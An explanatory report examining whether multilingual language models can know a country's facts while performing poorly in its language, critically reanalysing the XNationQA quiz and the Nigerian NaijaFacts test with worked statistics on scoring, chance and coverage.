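# Knowing a country's facts while failing in its language: factual knowledge and linguistic competence in multilingual language models

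## What does it mean to know a country's facts but fail in its language?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, and in the process it acquires facts, such as that Kaziranga National Park is in the Indian state of Assam. Multilingual models learn from text in several languages and can answer questions in any of them, but not equally well. A model may locate Kaziranga correctly when asked in English but wrongly when asked in Hindi.

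*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reported that models often did better on facts about India, China and Japan than on facts about Germany or Spain, yet performed poorly in Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The paper called this a decoupling of linguistic competence from cultural knowledge. Linguistic competence is how well a model understands and produces a language, regardless of which facts it knows. The knowledge here is parametric knowledge, meaning facts that a model can give from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up.

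### How a model acquires facts

A language model learns facts by being trained to predict text. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly on each passage to make the actual next word more probable. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein et al., 2025) describes this as lossy compression, because only some of the information in the text survives in the weights. The paper also distinguishes knowledge from memorisation. A model that can only reproduce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised it; to know the fact, the model must be able to use the information in other wordings.

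To study how models acquire knowledge, Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They then tested the models on wordings that had not been used for that person in training. The models first learned which attributes were common overall, then stalled before they began to connect particular attributes with particular people. The stall lasted longer when there were more people, almost in proportion to their number, which fits the idea that a model needs to see a person several times before it can learn anything specific about them. As soon as the models knew some individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never seen, so a fluent answer does not show that a model has learned the fact.

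Repetition matters in real training text too. For 1,197 facts in twelve languages, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, counted the training documents that mentioned both halves of each fact, for example "France" and "Paris". They compared these counts with the answers of OLMo-7B, an openly documented model trained mostly on English. The probability of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of the count, with a correlation of 0.93. They observed these frequencies rather than varying them, so the correlation alone does not prove cause, but it agrees with the controlled experiment on invented people. They counted each fact in the spelling of each language, so the same fact can be frequent in English and rare in Chinese. The model still answered correctly about some facts in non-English languages where those facts were rare,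 apparently with help from English, but only for a limited range of facts. Hindi was not among the twelve languages.

### Why a fact about India may come from an English page

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies huge numbers of web pages and makes them available for free. Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb are two training sets built from it. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts English at 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers.

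Developers then tilt the mixture further toward English. According to *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), they do this because English web text is abundant, varied and of good quality, and because most applications are in English, so they want to protect performance there. Few developers publish the resulting proportions, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by having each model generate 100,000 passages from only a start marker and identifying the language of each passage. English made up about 92% of the output for Llama 3.1, 75% for Gemma 3 and 73% for Qwen 3, against 43% in a sample of Common Crawl. For Llama 2, whose developers did publish their proportions, the method put the languages in roughly the right order, which supports the general pattern more than any single percentage.

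Hindi is not among the ten languages that Takase and Honda list separately, so in Llama 3.1 it must share the remaining 1.7% with every other unlisted language. Yet according to *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025), it is the only Indian language among the seven that Llama 3.1 supports besides English. Hindi has many speakers, but for training purposes it is close to a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available.

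Sources disagree about how little Hindi text exists on the web. W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by CSS frameworks*, from an ongoing survey of websites, finds Hindi on less than 0.1% of sites. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, puts Hindi at 3.8% of web pages and English at only 20%. W3Techs counts sites, whereas OBDILCI counts pages and estimates some of its figures. OBDILCI's figure for Hindi drops to 0.75% among the most visited sites.

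Much of what India publishes about itself is also in English. The National Informatics Centre, the Indian government's IT body, runs email for many public institutions. W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use National Informatics Centre* shows that 89.1% of these sites are in English and 9.2% are in Hindi. A model could learn a good deal about Indian ministries, districts and parks without processing a word of Hindi. Its training data might contain "Kaziranga" next to "Assam" in thousands of English documents, but only rarely contain the two names together in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

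### The language of the question and the country it concerns

People can easily mistake a model's poor Hindi for poor knowledge of India. The query language is the language in which someone asks the model a question, and an experimenter can vary it independently of the country the question is about. The table shows invented accuracies for each combination of query language and country.

| Query language | Questions about Germany | Questions about India |
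|---|---:|---:|
| English | 70% | 78% |
| Hindi | 42% | 45% |

The language effect, read down a column, is the accuracy lost when the same question is asked in another language. It is 78 − 45 = 33 points for India and 70 − 42 = 28 for Germany. The knowledge effect, read along a row, is the accuracy lost when a comparable question in the same language concerns a country about which the model has less factual knowledge. In English, this is 78 − 70 = 8 points for Germany compared with India.

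To show that knowledge and competence are decoupled, scores in the India column must be about as high as those in the Germany column, and scores in the Hindi row must be lower than those in the English row. If competence and knowledge went together, a model weak in Hindi would also lack facts about India, and its India scores would be low even in English. The 45% in the bottom right-hand cell is not enough evidence by itself, because poor language competence, missing facts or both could produce it.

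Comparing along a row is harder than comparing down a column. Down a column, the fact stays the same and only the wording changes, so the main risk is a bad translation. Along a row, the facts themselves change, and Germany has no exact counterpart to Kaziranga. If the Indian parks on a list happen to be famous and the German ones obscure, the columns will differ mostly because of the choice of parks, not because of the countries in general. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *NaijaFacts*, a test built around Nigeria, by asking about official statistics that exist for most countries, such as the fertility rate. They asked the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, each in English and four Nigerian languages.

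The two effects also interact. A model that correctly answers only 20% of open questions about a country in English cannot lose more than 20 points when the language changes, however poorly it handles the new language. A small language effect may therefore mean that the model handles the language well, or that its English score was already low.

### Closed books, four options and lucky guesses

All of this assumes closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its weights, without documents or web search. With search, a correct answer might show only that the model can find and read a page.

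Closed-book questions come in two common forms. An open question requires the model to produce the answer, such as "Assam". A multiple-choice question lists the answer among alternatives, so the model only has to pick it out. Tanwar and colleagues used four options. For parks, the three wrong ones were other regions of the same country, such as Kerala, Gujarat or Punjab for an Indian park, so knowing only that Kaziranga is in India doesn't help a model choose.

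Multiple choice makes scoring simple but rewards guessing. The chance level is the accuracy that random guessing would give, here 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 40% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, and a score of 25% to knowing none. Real models do not guess purely at random, since they can rule out an option or favour whichever comes first. Scores far below 25% typically mean that the model did not return any of the options in a form the scoring could match.

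### One question, four outcomes

Suppose a researcher asks a language model where Kaziranga is, once in English and once in Hindi, with the same four options. The model could be right in both languages, only in English, only in Hindi, or in neither, and it could get any of these results by guessing.

| Outcome | Model guesses in both languages | Model knows in English, guesses in Hindi |
|---|---:|---:|
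| Right in both | 6.25% | 25% |
| Right only in English | 18.75% | 75% |
| Right only in Hindi | 18.75% | 0% |
| Wrong in both | 56.25% | 0% |

A single question is weak evidence. Researchers need many questions, or several wordings of each, before they can rule out luck as a serious explanation for the pattern.

If the model answers correctly in both languages, its weights hold the fact and it can retrieve it when asked in either language. But it may have learned the location separately from English and Hindi pages and stored it twice, rather than using one stored fact for both languages.

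A model that answers correctly only in English has the fact, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain its wrong answer in Hindi. The model may have failed to link the Devanagari spelling to the park it had learned about as "Kaziranga", misparsed the question's grammar, or arrived at Assam but failed to match it to the Hindi name among the options. A clumsy translation of the question would produce the same result without any fault in the model.

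Even a model trained mostly on English can be right only in Hindi if Hindi sources cover the park better, or if an English spelling is rare or ambiguous. Such a result shows that English is not always the best language for testing what a model knows. It is poor evidence of general skill in Hindi, because a model can associate one place name with another without being able to follow a Hindi newspaper article.

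If a model answers wrongly in both English and Hindi, most people would conclude that it lacks the fact, and often they will be right. But the model might still answer correctly in another language or if the question were worded differently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a wrong answer can be about what a model knows, even within one language.

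### Storing, retrieving and expressing

Calderon and colleagues separate whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. They tested storage of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving each model the passage in which a fact had appeared, cut off just before the key name or date. In one version the model had to continue the passage, and in another it had to answer a direct question placed at the end. Success in either counted as evidence of storage. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions without the passage, including two that reversed the direction of the source. For instance, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

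The strongest of the 13 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not give directly. A model had to pass all four questions about a fact to be counted as knowing it, but the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. The percentages would probably be worse for facts from a district gazetteer. Even so, the result shows that a wrong answer does not necessarily mean the model lacks the fact. The form of the question also matters, since models found reversed questions harder to answer but were no worse at recognising the right answer among several options.

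These tests changed the wording and direction of a question but not its language. A Hindi question about a fact learned in English differs more from the original passage than any English rewording does, so we can reasonably expect models to have trouble retrieving the fact there too, though this would need to be tested separately.

A change of language also makes the answer harder to express. The model must put the fact it has retrieved into words, in the right script and with the name that Hindi speakers use. Afolabi and colleagues tested for this difficulty directly by leaving the question in the Nigerian language and asking for the answer in English. If accuracy rises, the model had the fact and was failing to express it. If accuracy doesn't change, expression was probably not the obstacle. The model may still have misunderstood the question, or failed to retrieve a fact that it can give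 when asked in English.

When a model fails in a country's language, the fact may be missing from its weights, or the model may hold the fact but be unable to retrieve it from a question in that language, or it may retrieve the fact but express it badly. These failures need different remedies. If the fact is missing, the model needs training text that contains it, in any language, and improving its Hindi alone will not supply it. If the model already holds the fact, more text about India may not help, and the model needs to get better at retrieving the fact from a Hindi question or expressing it in Hindi.

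## What did the study that reported the split find, and do its numbers support it?

The claim that a model can know a country's facts and still fail in its language comes from XNationQA, a quiz that Tanwar and colleagues presented in November 2025. It covers 1,760 entities (wars, leaders, monuments and national parks) from nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Russia, Mexico, India, China and Japan. Each entity has four differently worded questions, and each question appears in seven languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese), for a total of 49,280 questions.

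The paper describes the quiz as a test of cultural literacy, a term from education research for the common knowledge that members of a society rely on to understand one another. The questions are narrower. They ask for the year a war began, the year a leader was born, or the region that contains a national park or a UNESCO World Heritage Site (the "monuments"). Each question has one correct answer and is easy to score in seven languages, but a model could know all these facts and still misunderstand a story about an Indian wedding.

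### From a Wikipedia list to a question in Hindi

Tanwar and colleagues took their lists of entities from English Wikipedia and most of the answers from its companion database, Wikidata. They filled in the missing answers by hand. They wrote four English templates for each topic and country, such as "Where in China is … located?", and inserted the entities' names.

The wrong options for monuments, as for parks, are random regions of the same country. For questions about years, the paper describes the wrong options as the correct year plus or minus a random number between 5 and 10. The samples that Tanwar and colleagues print stray a little from that range. The Navarrese Civil War began in 1451, and the wrong options are 1436, 1439 and 1460. Either way, knowing only the right century isn't enough to pick the correct year.

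Google Translate then translated the templates, and GPT-4 translated the names and answer options. The researchers used machine translation because Wikidata has no name in some languages for many lesser-known entities. Using only entities with a name in every language would have excluded places such as the Mahatma Gandhi Marine National Park and made the quiz less representative of India. However, GPT-4 sometimes had to supply a Japanese or Russian name where no established one may exist, so a model could have learned a lot about the park and still not recognise its translated name.

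The translation checks would not reliably catch wrong or unfamiliar names. One speaker per language graded 1,000 questions for grammar, fluency and cohesion, with an average mark of 4.55 out of 5, but a well-written Hindi question about the wrong park would also earn a high mark. The researchers also translated questions back into English and compared the wording. This can reveal a garbled name, but not whether Japanese speakers use the name GPT-4 chose. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, so it may have had an advantage in recognising names it had produced.

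### The models

The main results cover eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4; Meta's LLaMA-2 (in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion); Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral, both from the French company Mistral; and Aya and Bloomz, whose training covers 101 and 46 languages respectively. An appendix adds LLaMA-3.1 and two sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese model family. To save money, the researchers asked GPT-4 only one question per entity in each language, 12,320 in total, but asked the other models all four wordings.

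These models are old by late 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled several versions of GPT-4 for removal from its developer interface on October 23, 2026. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models know. They still matter for the argument about knowledge and language, which depends on how the scores compare with one another.

### Accuracy by query language

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on each topic in each query language, over all nine countries.

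| Topic | English | German | Spanish | Russian | Hindi | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monuments | 96.1% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 92.0% | 87.9% | 92.2% | 80.8% |
| Leaders | 62.3% | 62.3% | 63.3% | 55.7% | 47.3% | 48.0% | 48.3% |
| Wars | 74.1% | 69.4% | 69.0% | 67.8% | 57.8% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| National parks | 97.3% | 94.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% | 83.1% | 74.6% | 60.0% |

The Russian monuments score of 92.0% is almost certainly a misprint. The paper also gives average monuments scores of 92.08% for the four Western languages and 89.88% for all seven, and both are correct only if the Russian score is about 80.1%. If so, Russian was GPT-4's weakest language for monuments, slightly below Chinese, which matters for the comparison between countries.

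The open models lost far more accuracy. Mixtral placed 91% of the national parks correctly in English and 20% in Hindi. Over the whole quiz, GPT-4 averaged 72%, Mixtral 60% and LLaMA-3 59%, and the other models scored between 30% and 43%. Aya and Bloomz scored lowest, although they cover many languages, and did little better than chance on questions about years.

Tanwar and colleagues group English, German, Spanish and Russian as Western languages and find that models usually score higher in these. They report statistically significant differences for 30 of the 32 combinations of model and topic. The general pattern is clear, although in one of the significant cases Bloomz did better in the non-Western languages, answering 34.0% of the war questions correctly compared with 28.8% in the Western ones.

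Differences in script may explain much of the split. German and Spanish questions can usually keep a name such as "Kaziranga" in its English spelling, so it matches the spelling in the English pages a model learned from. Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese questions have to respell it. LLaMA-3 scored 89% on monuments in German and 88% in Spanish, but 63% in Chinese, 57% in Russian, 55% in Japanese and 54% in Hindi, so its Russian score falls among those for the non-Western languages. But Mixtral scored 82% in Russian, close to its German score, so script cannot be the whole explanation.

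GPT-4's Chinese scores also suggest that names are part of the problem. GPT-4 did worse in Chinese than in Hindi on monuments (by 7 points) and parks (by 23 points), even though Chinese is much better represented on the web. On leaders and wars, where the options are years, it did about equally well in the two languages. Hindi's script, Devanagari, spells out foreign names roughly by sound, whereas Chinese uses characters that only approximate the sound, and translators can choose different ones. Unfamiliar renderings of place names could therefore have lowered the Chinese scores without any weakness in GPT-4's general command of Chinese.

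### How many facts carry over between languages?

Two models can have the same accuracy in English and Hindi even if one answers correctly about the same parks in both languages and the other about a different set in each. Tanwar and colleagues introduced two measures to distinguish these cases.

Total Coverage starts from the entities that a model "covers" in a language, meaning those for which it answers at least three of the four questions correctly. If *C*ₗ is the set of entities covered in language *l*, then

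Total Coverage = |∩ *C*ₗ| / |∪ *C*ₗ|

The numerator counts the entities covered in every language, and the denominator counts those covered in at least one. Smooth Coverage gives partial credit. For each entity *e*, let *m*ₗ(*e*) be the share of the four questions that the model answers correctly in language *l*. Then

Smooth Coverage = the average over all entities of min *m*ₗ(*e*) / (max *m*ₗ(*e*) + ε)

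The minimum and maximum run over the languages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the quiz contained only three Indian parks and two languages:

| Park | Correct in English | Correct in Hindi | Covered in | Minimum ÷ maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Kaziranga | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | both | 0.75 |
| Gir | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | English only | 0.25 |
| Periyar | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | neither | 1.00 |

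The model covers two parks in at least one language and one park in both, so its Total Coverage is 1/2, or 50%. Its Smooth Coverage is (0.75 + 0.25 + 1.00)/3, or 67%. Periyar contributes the maximum score of 1.00 to Smooth Coverage, even though the model got half the Periyar questions wrong, because the model did equally badly in both languages.

If the model had answered every question about Periyar wrongly, Total Coverage would stay at 50%, but Smooth Coverage would fall to 33%. Smooth Coverage counts a fact that a model doesn't know in any language as a complete failure to transfer it between languages. Low scores from weak models are therefore hard to interpret, because they may come from missing facts.

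Across all seven languages, GPT-4's Total Coverage was 63% for monuments, 28% for leaders, 47% for wars and 44% for parks. Most scores for the open models were below 10%. Mixtral scored 2% on monuments across all seven languages, but 72% across the four Western ones.

Part of that jump comes from how Total Coverage is calculated. Adding a language can only shrink the set of entities covered in every language and enlarge the set covered in at least one, so the score can never rise. A fairer comparison is between the four Western languages and another group of four (English, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese). For parks, GPT-4 scored 86% in the first group and 48% in the second, while Mixtral scored 60% and 1%. The gap is real, but a single language in which a model does very poorly is enough to pull the second score close to zero.

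GPT-4 answered only one question per entity, so the three-out-of-four rule cannot apply to it, and its scores are not strictly comparable with the other models' scores. A model that guesses at random covers an entity 25% of the time with one question, but only 5% of the time when it must get three of four right.

GPT-4's results are easier to convert into numbers of facts because there is just one question. Each answer is right or wrong, so both measures have the same numerator, and the published percentages correspond to whole numbers. GPT-4 placed 174 of the 281 monuments correctly in all seven languages, and 278 in at least one. For the 473 parks, the counts were 208 and 469. Seven blind guesses would include at least one correct answer 87% of the time, so being right in at least one language is weak evidence. But all seven guesses would be correct only about once in 16,000 attempts, so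 being right in every language is strong evidence, and GPT-4 could evidently give most of the monument locations in all the quiz's languages.

### Accuracy by country

Tanwar and colleagues also averaged the same answers by country instead of by language. The next table gives GPT-4's accuracy on each topic, averaged over the seven query languages, with the number of entities in brackets. The last column is the unweighted average of the four topics. The paper gives only each country's share of all entities, but the number for each topic can be worked out from the published percentages, because each percentage must be a whole number of correct answers out of a whole number of questions. These numbers add up to exactly 1,760.

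| Country | Monuments | Leaders | Wars | National parks | Average of topics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 95.8% (24) | 81.0% (45) | 79.5% (74) | 93.3% (62) | 87.4% |
| China | 85.4% (49) | 63.1% (12) | 93.5% (11) | 85.7% (5) | 81.9% |
| United Kingdom | 92.9% (32) | 52.8% (36) | 76.5% (98) | 98.1% (15) | 80.1% |
| India | 95.9% (42) | 56.1% (14) | 71.4% (87) | 87.3% (216) | 77.7% |
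| Japan | 92.1% (20) | 45.7% (61) | 82.4% (43) | 87.8% (34) | 77.0% |
| Spain | 93.2% (21) | 55.5% (17) | 59.3% (255) | 83.0% (16) | 72.8% |
| Germany | 79.7% (45) | 59.0% (30) | 78.3% (29) | 66.7% (15) | 70.9% |
| Mexico | 94.0% (26) | 46.2% (64) | 56.8% (46) | 76.6% (64) | 68.4% |
| Russia | 93.5% (22) | 50.3% (21) | 31.1% (63) | 73.3% (46) | 62.1% |

GPT-4 did worse in Hindi, Chinese and Japanese than in German or Spanish on most topics, yet it scored higher on facts about India, China and Japan than on facts about Germany and Spain. On monuments, it scored 95.9% for India and 79.7% for Germany. Tanwar and colleagues base the paper's central claim of decoupling on this pattern, and conclude that a model can know a great deal about a nation "even if it cannot express that knowledge effectively in that nation's primary language". They cite their table of scores by language in support, but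 the relevant country scores are in an appendix.

The United States nevertheless has the highest average, and the United Kingdom ranks third. The authors were surprised by the comparison with Germany and Spain, not with Western countries in general.

### Does GPT-4 know India better than Germany?

Which country the models know better depends on the topic. All eight models are better at locating monuments and parks in India than in Germany. Germany leads by 3 points on leaders, but that difference means little because the quiz contains only 14 Indian leaders, and getting one of them right or wrong in all seven languages would move India's score by 7 points. Germany's 7-point lead on wars is more convincing because all eight models are better at dating German wars than Indian ones.

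A country's overall score also depends on how much each topic counts. GPT-4 did well on the parks that make up 60% of the Indian entities and badly on the wars that make up 83% of the Spanish ones. If all of GPT-4's answers about a country count equally, India scores 83% and Spain 63%. If the four topics count equally, India scores 78% and Spain 73%, so about three-quarters of the 20-point gap comes from the mix of topics. The weighting also changes whether Japan or Germany scores higher. Germany leads by 2 points when every answer counts equally, and Japan leads by 6 when every topic does.

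Averaging the scores over seven languages is also a problem. In the appendix, Tanwar and colleagues note that GPT-4 does poorly on questions about Germany in Russian, especially those about monuments and parks. A low score in Russian lowers the average for Germany, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 lacks facts about the country.

The published figures limit how much this could matter. Germany's monument score averages 79.7% across seven languages, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Given that average and spread, dropping the lowest score could raise the average to about 88% at most. India would still average at least 95% without Russian. The Russian questions could therefore account for roughly half of the 16-point gap between India and Germany, but at least 7 points would remain.

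A comparison in English alone would be fairer, since it would hold the language fixed and GPT-4 handles English best. The appendix has charts of the scores for each pair of country and language, but the argument for decoupling uses averages over all seven languages. In English, there is little room for a large gap on monuments, because GPT-4 made only 11 mistakes on all 281 monuments, 45 of which are in Germany. Even if GPT-4 made no mistakes about India, Germany would need seven or eight of those 11 mistakes to trail India by 16 points. That could happen, but if the mistakes were spread evenly, Germany would have about two and score around 96%.

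Even in English, the questions about India and Germany would not be equally hard. The wrong options for Indian parks are states, of which India has 28. In the sample question about Tablas de Daimiel, a Spanish park, the model must choose between Ciudad Real, Lleida, Granada and León, which are four of Spain's 50 provinces. Many Indian states have tens of millions of inhabitants and appear in far more text than a small Spanish province. The war lists also differ in length, and a longer list is likely to include more obscure wars. Spain's list has 255 wars, including a fifteenth-century civil war in Navarre. China's has only 11, and GPT-4 dated these correctly 94% of the time.

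Longer lists do not always favour India, however. The quiz includes 216 Indian parks and 15 German ones, so the Indian list might contain more obscure names, which would lower India's score. India's lead on parks is therefore more impressive, although 15 parks are too few to say much about Germany. Matched questions about several countries, like those of Afolabi and colleagues, reduce the problem of unequal lists.

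### Scores far below chance

Some models did much worse than they would have by guessing. LLaMA-2-7B got 43 of 1,124 questions (3.8%) right on monuments in Hindi, while random guessing would have gotten about 281 right. Qwen3-14B scored 3.75% on leaders in Japanese. The problem also affects English, where Qwen3-8B scored 12% on leaders, compared with 48% in Spanish.

A systematic misconception cannot explain such scores, because the wrong options are random. The scoring probably often failed to recognise the models' answers. Tanwar and colleagues let each model generate text and then matched it with the correct answer. If the answers that matched an option were correct at least 25% of the time, then at most 15% of LLaMA-2-7B's Hindi answers on monuments matched any option. The other 85% or more would be refusals, answers in the wrong language, unexpected spellings or other responses counted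 as errors.

Answering in the wrong language may have lowered LLaMA-2's scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found that Llama Instruct and Mistral models often fail to reply in the language of the question, sometimes writing the whole response in English. A model that replies "Assam" to a Hindi question has named the right state, but its reply does not match the option, which is written in Devanagari.

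Another multilingual test shows how much scoring can distort a comparison between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, Swastik R (2026) gave eight models 980 science and mathematics questions with images, in English and six Indian languages. The scoring program looked for a Latin letter or a number and counted any other response as wrong. For one model, Aya-Vision-8B, the share of responses with no usable answer rose from 9.1% in English to 54.3% in the Dravidian languages Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The model appeared to lose 13.2 points more in these languages than in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. When Swastik R excluded the unusable responses, or gave them the score expected from guessing, the difference shrank to between 4.1 and 6.2 points.

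In mathematics, most of a gap between languages disappeared once researchers fixed the test. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined a standard set of 250 school problems in eleven languages in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*. GPT-5 seemed to do 17.6 points worse in French than in English. Reading French number formats correctly, where "2.000" means two thousand, recovered about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions and translations recovered another 8.4. English scores also rose slightly, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score rose from 45% to 91%, mainly because the original scoring had not recognised Bengali numerals.

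These tests measured reasoning, and a model that understands the question can work out a sum in any language. But it may really be unable to recall a fact about a park in Hindi, so a corrected XNationQA would not necessarily show such a small gap. GPT-4's scores are mostly well above chance, and its lower accuracy in Hindi and Chinese is probably not due to formatting alone. For the open models, however, we can't tell from their very low scores how many facts they lack in a language.

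Several scores above chance are also suspicious. LLaMA-3.1 located 37% of monuments correctly in English and 78% in Spanish, and LLaMA-3 located 59% and 88%. These models learned mostly from English, so it is hard to believe that their knowledge of monuments is better in Spanish. GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions about leaders correctly in English, while LLaMA-3, a much smaller model, answered 80% and Mixtral 89%. The paper does not explain these results, which suggest that the scoring also affected the models' stronger languages.

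A simple alternative for multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options and take the most probable one as its answer. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) did this with 3,300 four-option trivia questions in six languages. The model does not need to write anything, so it always has an answer, and a score far below 25% becomes very unlikely. This method would have worked for the open models in XNationQA, whose probabilities anyone can compute. It would show whether LLaMA-2 assigns the highest probability to the correct state in a Hindi question even when it does not write that state in the expected form.

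### Quiz scores as a measure of language

Tanwar and colleagues make a claim about linguistic competence and cultural knowledge, but they measured only the accuracy of factual answers. They treat accuracy averaged by query language as competence, and the accuracy of the same answers averaged by country as knowledge. They did not test whether a model could follow a Hindi paragraph, choose the correct verb form or write an intelligible reply.

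A model might write excellent Hindi and still give the wrong state for the park, for instance because it does not recognise the park's name in Devanagari. Later researchers have tested grammar separately from factual knowledge, which can distinguish such a case from weak Hindi.

The results also don't show that a model "cannot express" its knowledge, since it may have failed at an earlier step. Multiple-choice questions make expression easier, because the correct Hindi name is already among the options. Showing that expression is the problem would have required varying the language of the answer while keeping the language of the question the same.

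### Facts chosen from English Wikipedia

XNationQA tests region-anchored facts, which concern a particular place but are widely documented, including in English. Tanwar and colleagues say they chose this kind of knowledge. UNESCO sites have an international audience by definition, and reference works everywhere cover wars and heads of state.

The quiz takes its lists of entities from English Wikipedia, which favours English as a query language. A fact about India that appears on a Hindi news site but not in English Wikipedia is unlikely to enter the quiz, so there are few questions that models could answer better in Hindi. The choice of source may also make India look better known than it is. A model that has learned everything in English Wikipedia about Indian parks could score very well and still know none of the facts found only in local newspapers and district records. The high score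 for India is evidence that models know what English sources report about India, but it would be risky to generalise from it to other kinds of knowledge.

### The ranking of languages and the ranking of countries

One finding holds despite these objections. The three strongest models, GPT-4, Mixtral and LLaMA-3, did not always know more about countries whose languages they handled better. With the four topics weighted equally, all three scored higher on India, China and Japan than on Germany and Spain, although they handled German and Spanish better. Each also scored highest on the United States or the United Kingdom and lowest on Russia and Mexico, even though Spanish, Mexico's main language, was one of the best query languages.

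Some of the weaker models were exceptions. Mistral-7B, whose developer concentrated on European languages, scored 51% on Germany, 47% on India, 45% on China and 41% on Japan. The questions also differed in difficulty between countries, so a different set could change the order of the countries. But a language's position in the first ranking was clearly a poor predictor of its country's position in the second.

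This result is weaker than a decoupling of linguistic competence from factual knowledge. It is also less surprising, because much of what Indians publish about India is in English and the quiz's lists come from an English-language encyclopedia.

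## When a model gets a country's facts wrong, is the fact missing or the language weak?

XNationQA couldn't show whether a model lacked a fact or was weak in the language, because its questions about India concerned different parks, leaders and wars from its questions about Germany. NaijaFacts, the test that Afolabi and colleagues built around Nigeria, asks the same questions about three countries in five languages. The eight models they tested were less accurate in Nigerian languages than in English, and less accurate about Nigeria than about the United Kingdom or the United States. Changing the country reduced accuracy more than changing the language did, though the difference was smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests.

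### One hundred questions about three countries

Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health, such as the country's fertility rate, and about how the government collects its figures. They wrote the questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and then translated them into English. Any awkwardness from translation should therefore appear in the English version, whereas in XNationQA it appeared in the other languages, which were machine-translated.

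The researchers then asked each question about the United Kingdom and the United States, using the nearest equivalent where a direct swap made no sense. That gave 1,500 questions per model. The answers for Nigeria come mainly from a large household survey, and the rest come from the national statistical agencies. For the other two countries, an AI research assistant looked up the official figures and the native speakers checked them.

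Six of the models were general-purpose: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, are much smaller, and their developers had trained them further on African languages. All the questions were open-ended, so lucky guesses matter much less than in a four-option quiz. Claude Opus 5 marked every answer, including its own, and the researchers did not check its marks against a human's.

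The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight models.

| Query language | United Kingdom | United States | Nigeria |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 49.2 | 50.2 | 20.1 |
| Pidgin | 44.9 | 44.2 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.2 | 35.1 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 34.2 | 33.5 | 13.2 |
| Yorùbá | 27.5 | 26.6 | 11.2 |
| Average of the four Nigerian languages | 35.5 | 34.9 | 14.3 |

### What the country costs and what the language costs

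In English, the models correctly answered 49–50% of the questions about the UK and the US but only 20% of those about Nigeria, a knowledge effect of about 30 points. The gap appears in every language in the table, though it shrinks to about 16 points in Yorùbá. Accuracy is lower in Yorùbá than in English, by 9 points for questions about Nigeria, 22 for the UK and 24 for the US.

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge effect dominates, because it is 30 points and the language effect is only 9. But the models' scores started at about 50% when the country changed and only 20% when the language of the Nigerian questions changed, so they had less room to fall in the second case. A fairer comparison starts both changes from English questions about the UK. Switching the country to Nigeria then lowers the score by 29 points, and switching the language to Yorùbá lowers it by 22. The knowledge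 effect is still larger, but by about a third.

Switching from English to another language lowers accuracy more on questions about the UK and the US because the models answered more of those correctly in English. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 British questions and 20 of 100 Nigerian ones in English, and misses 45% of those when asked in Yorùbá. It then loses 22 or 23 British answers and 9 Nigerian ones, which is almost exactly what happened. The next table shows each score as a share of the English score for the same country.

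| Query language | United Kingdom | United States | Nigeria |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pidgin | 91% | 88% | 87% |
| Hausa | 72% | 70% | 75% |
| Igbo | 70% | 67% | 66% |
| Yorùbá | 56% | 53% | 56% |

The rows are nearly constant. To a good approximation,

accuracy ≈ *K* × *r*

where *K* is the accuracy on a country's questions in English and *r* is the share that remains in the query language. Yorùbá removes a little under half of the correct answers whichever country the question is about. Models might have been expected to handle Yorùbá better when the subject was Nigeria, since the two often occur together in text, but the averages show no such advantage.

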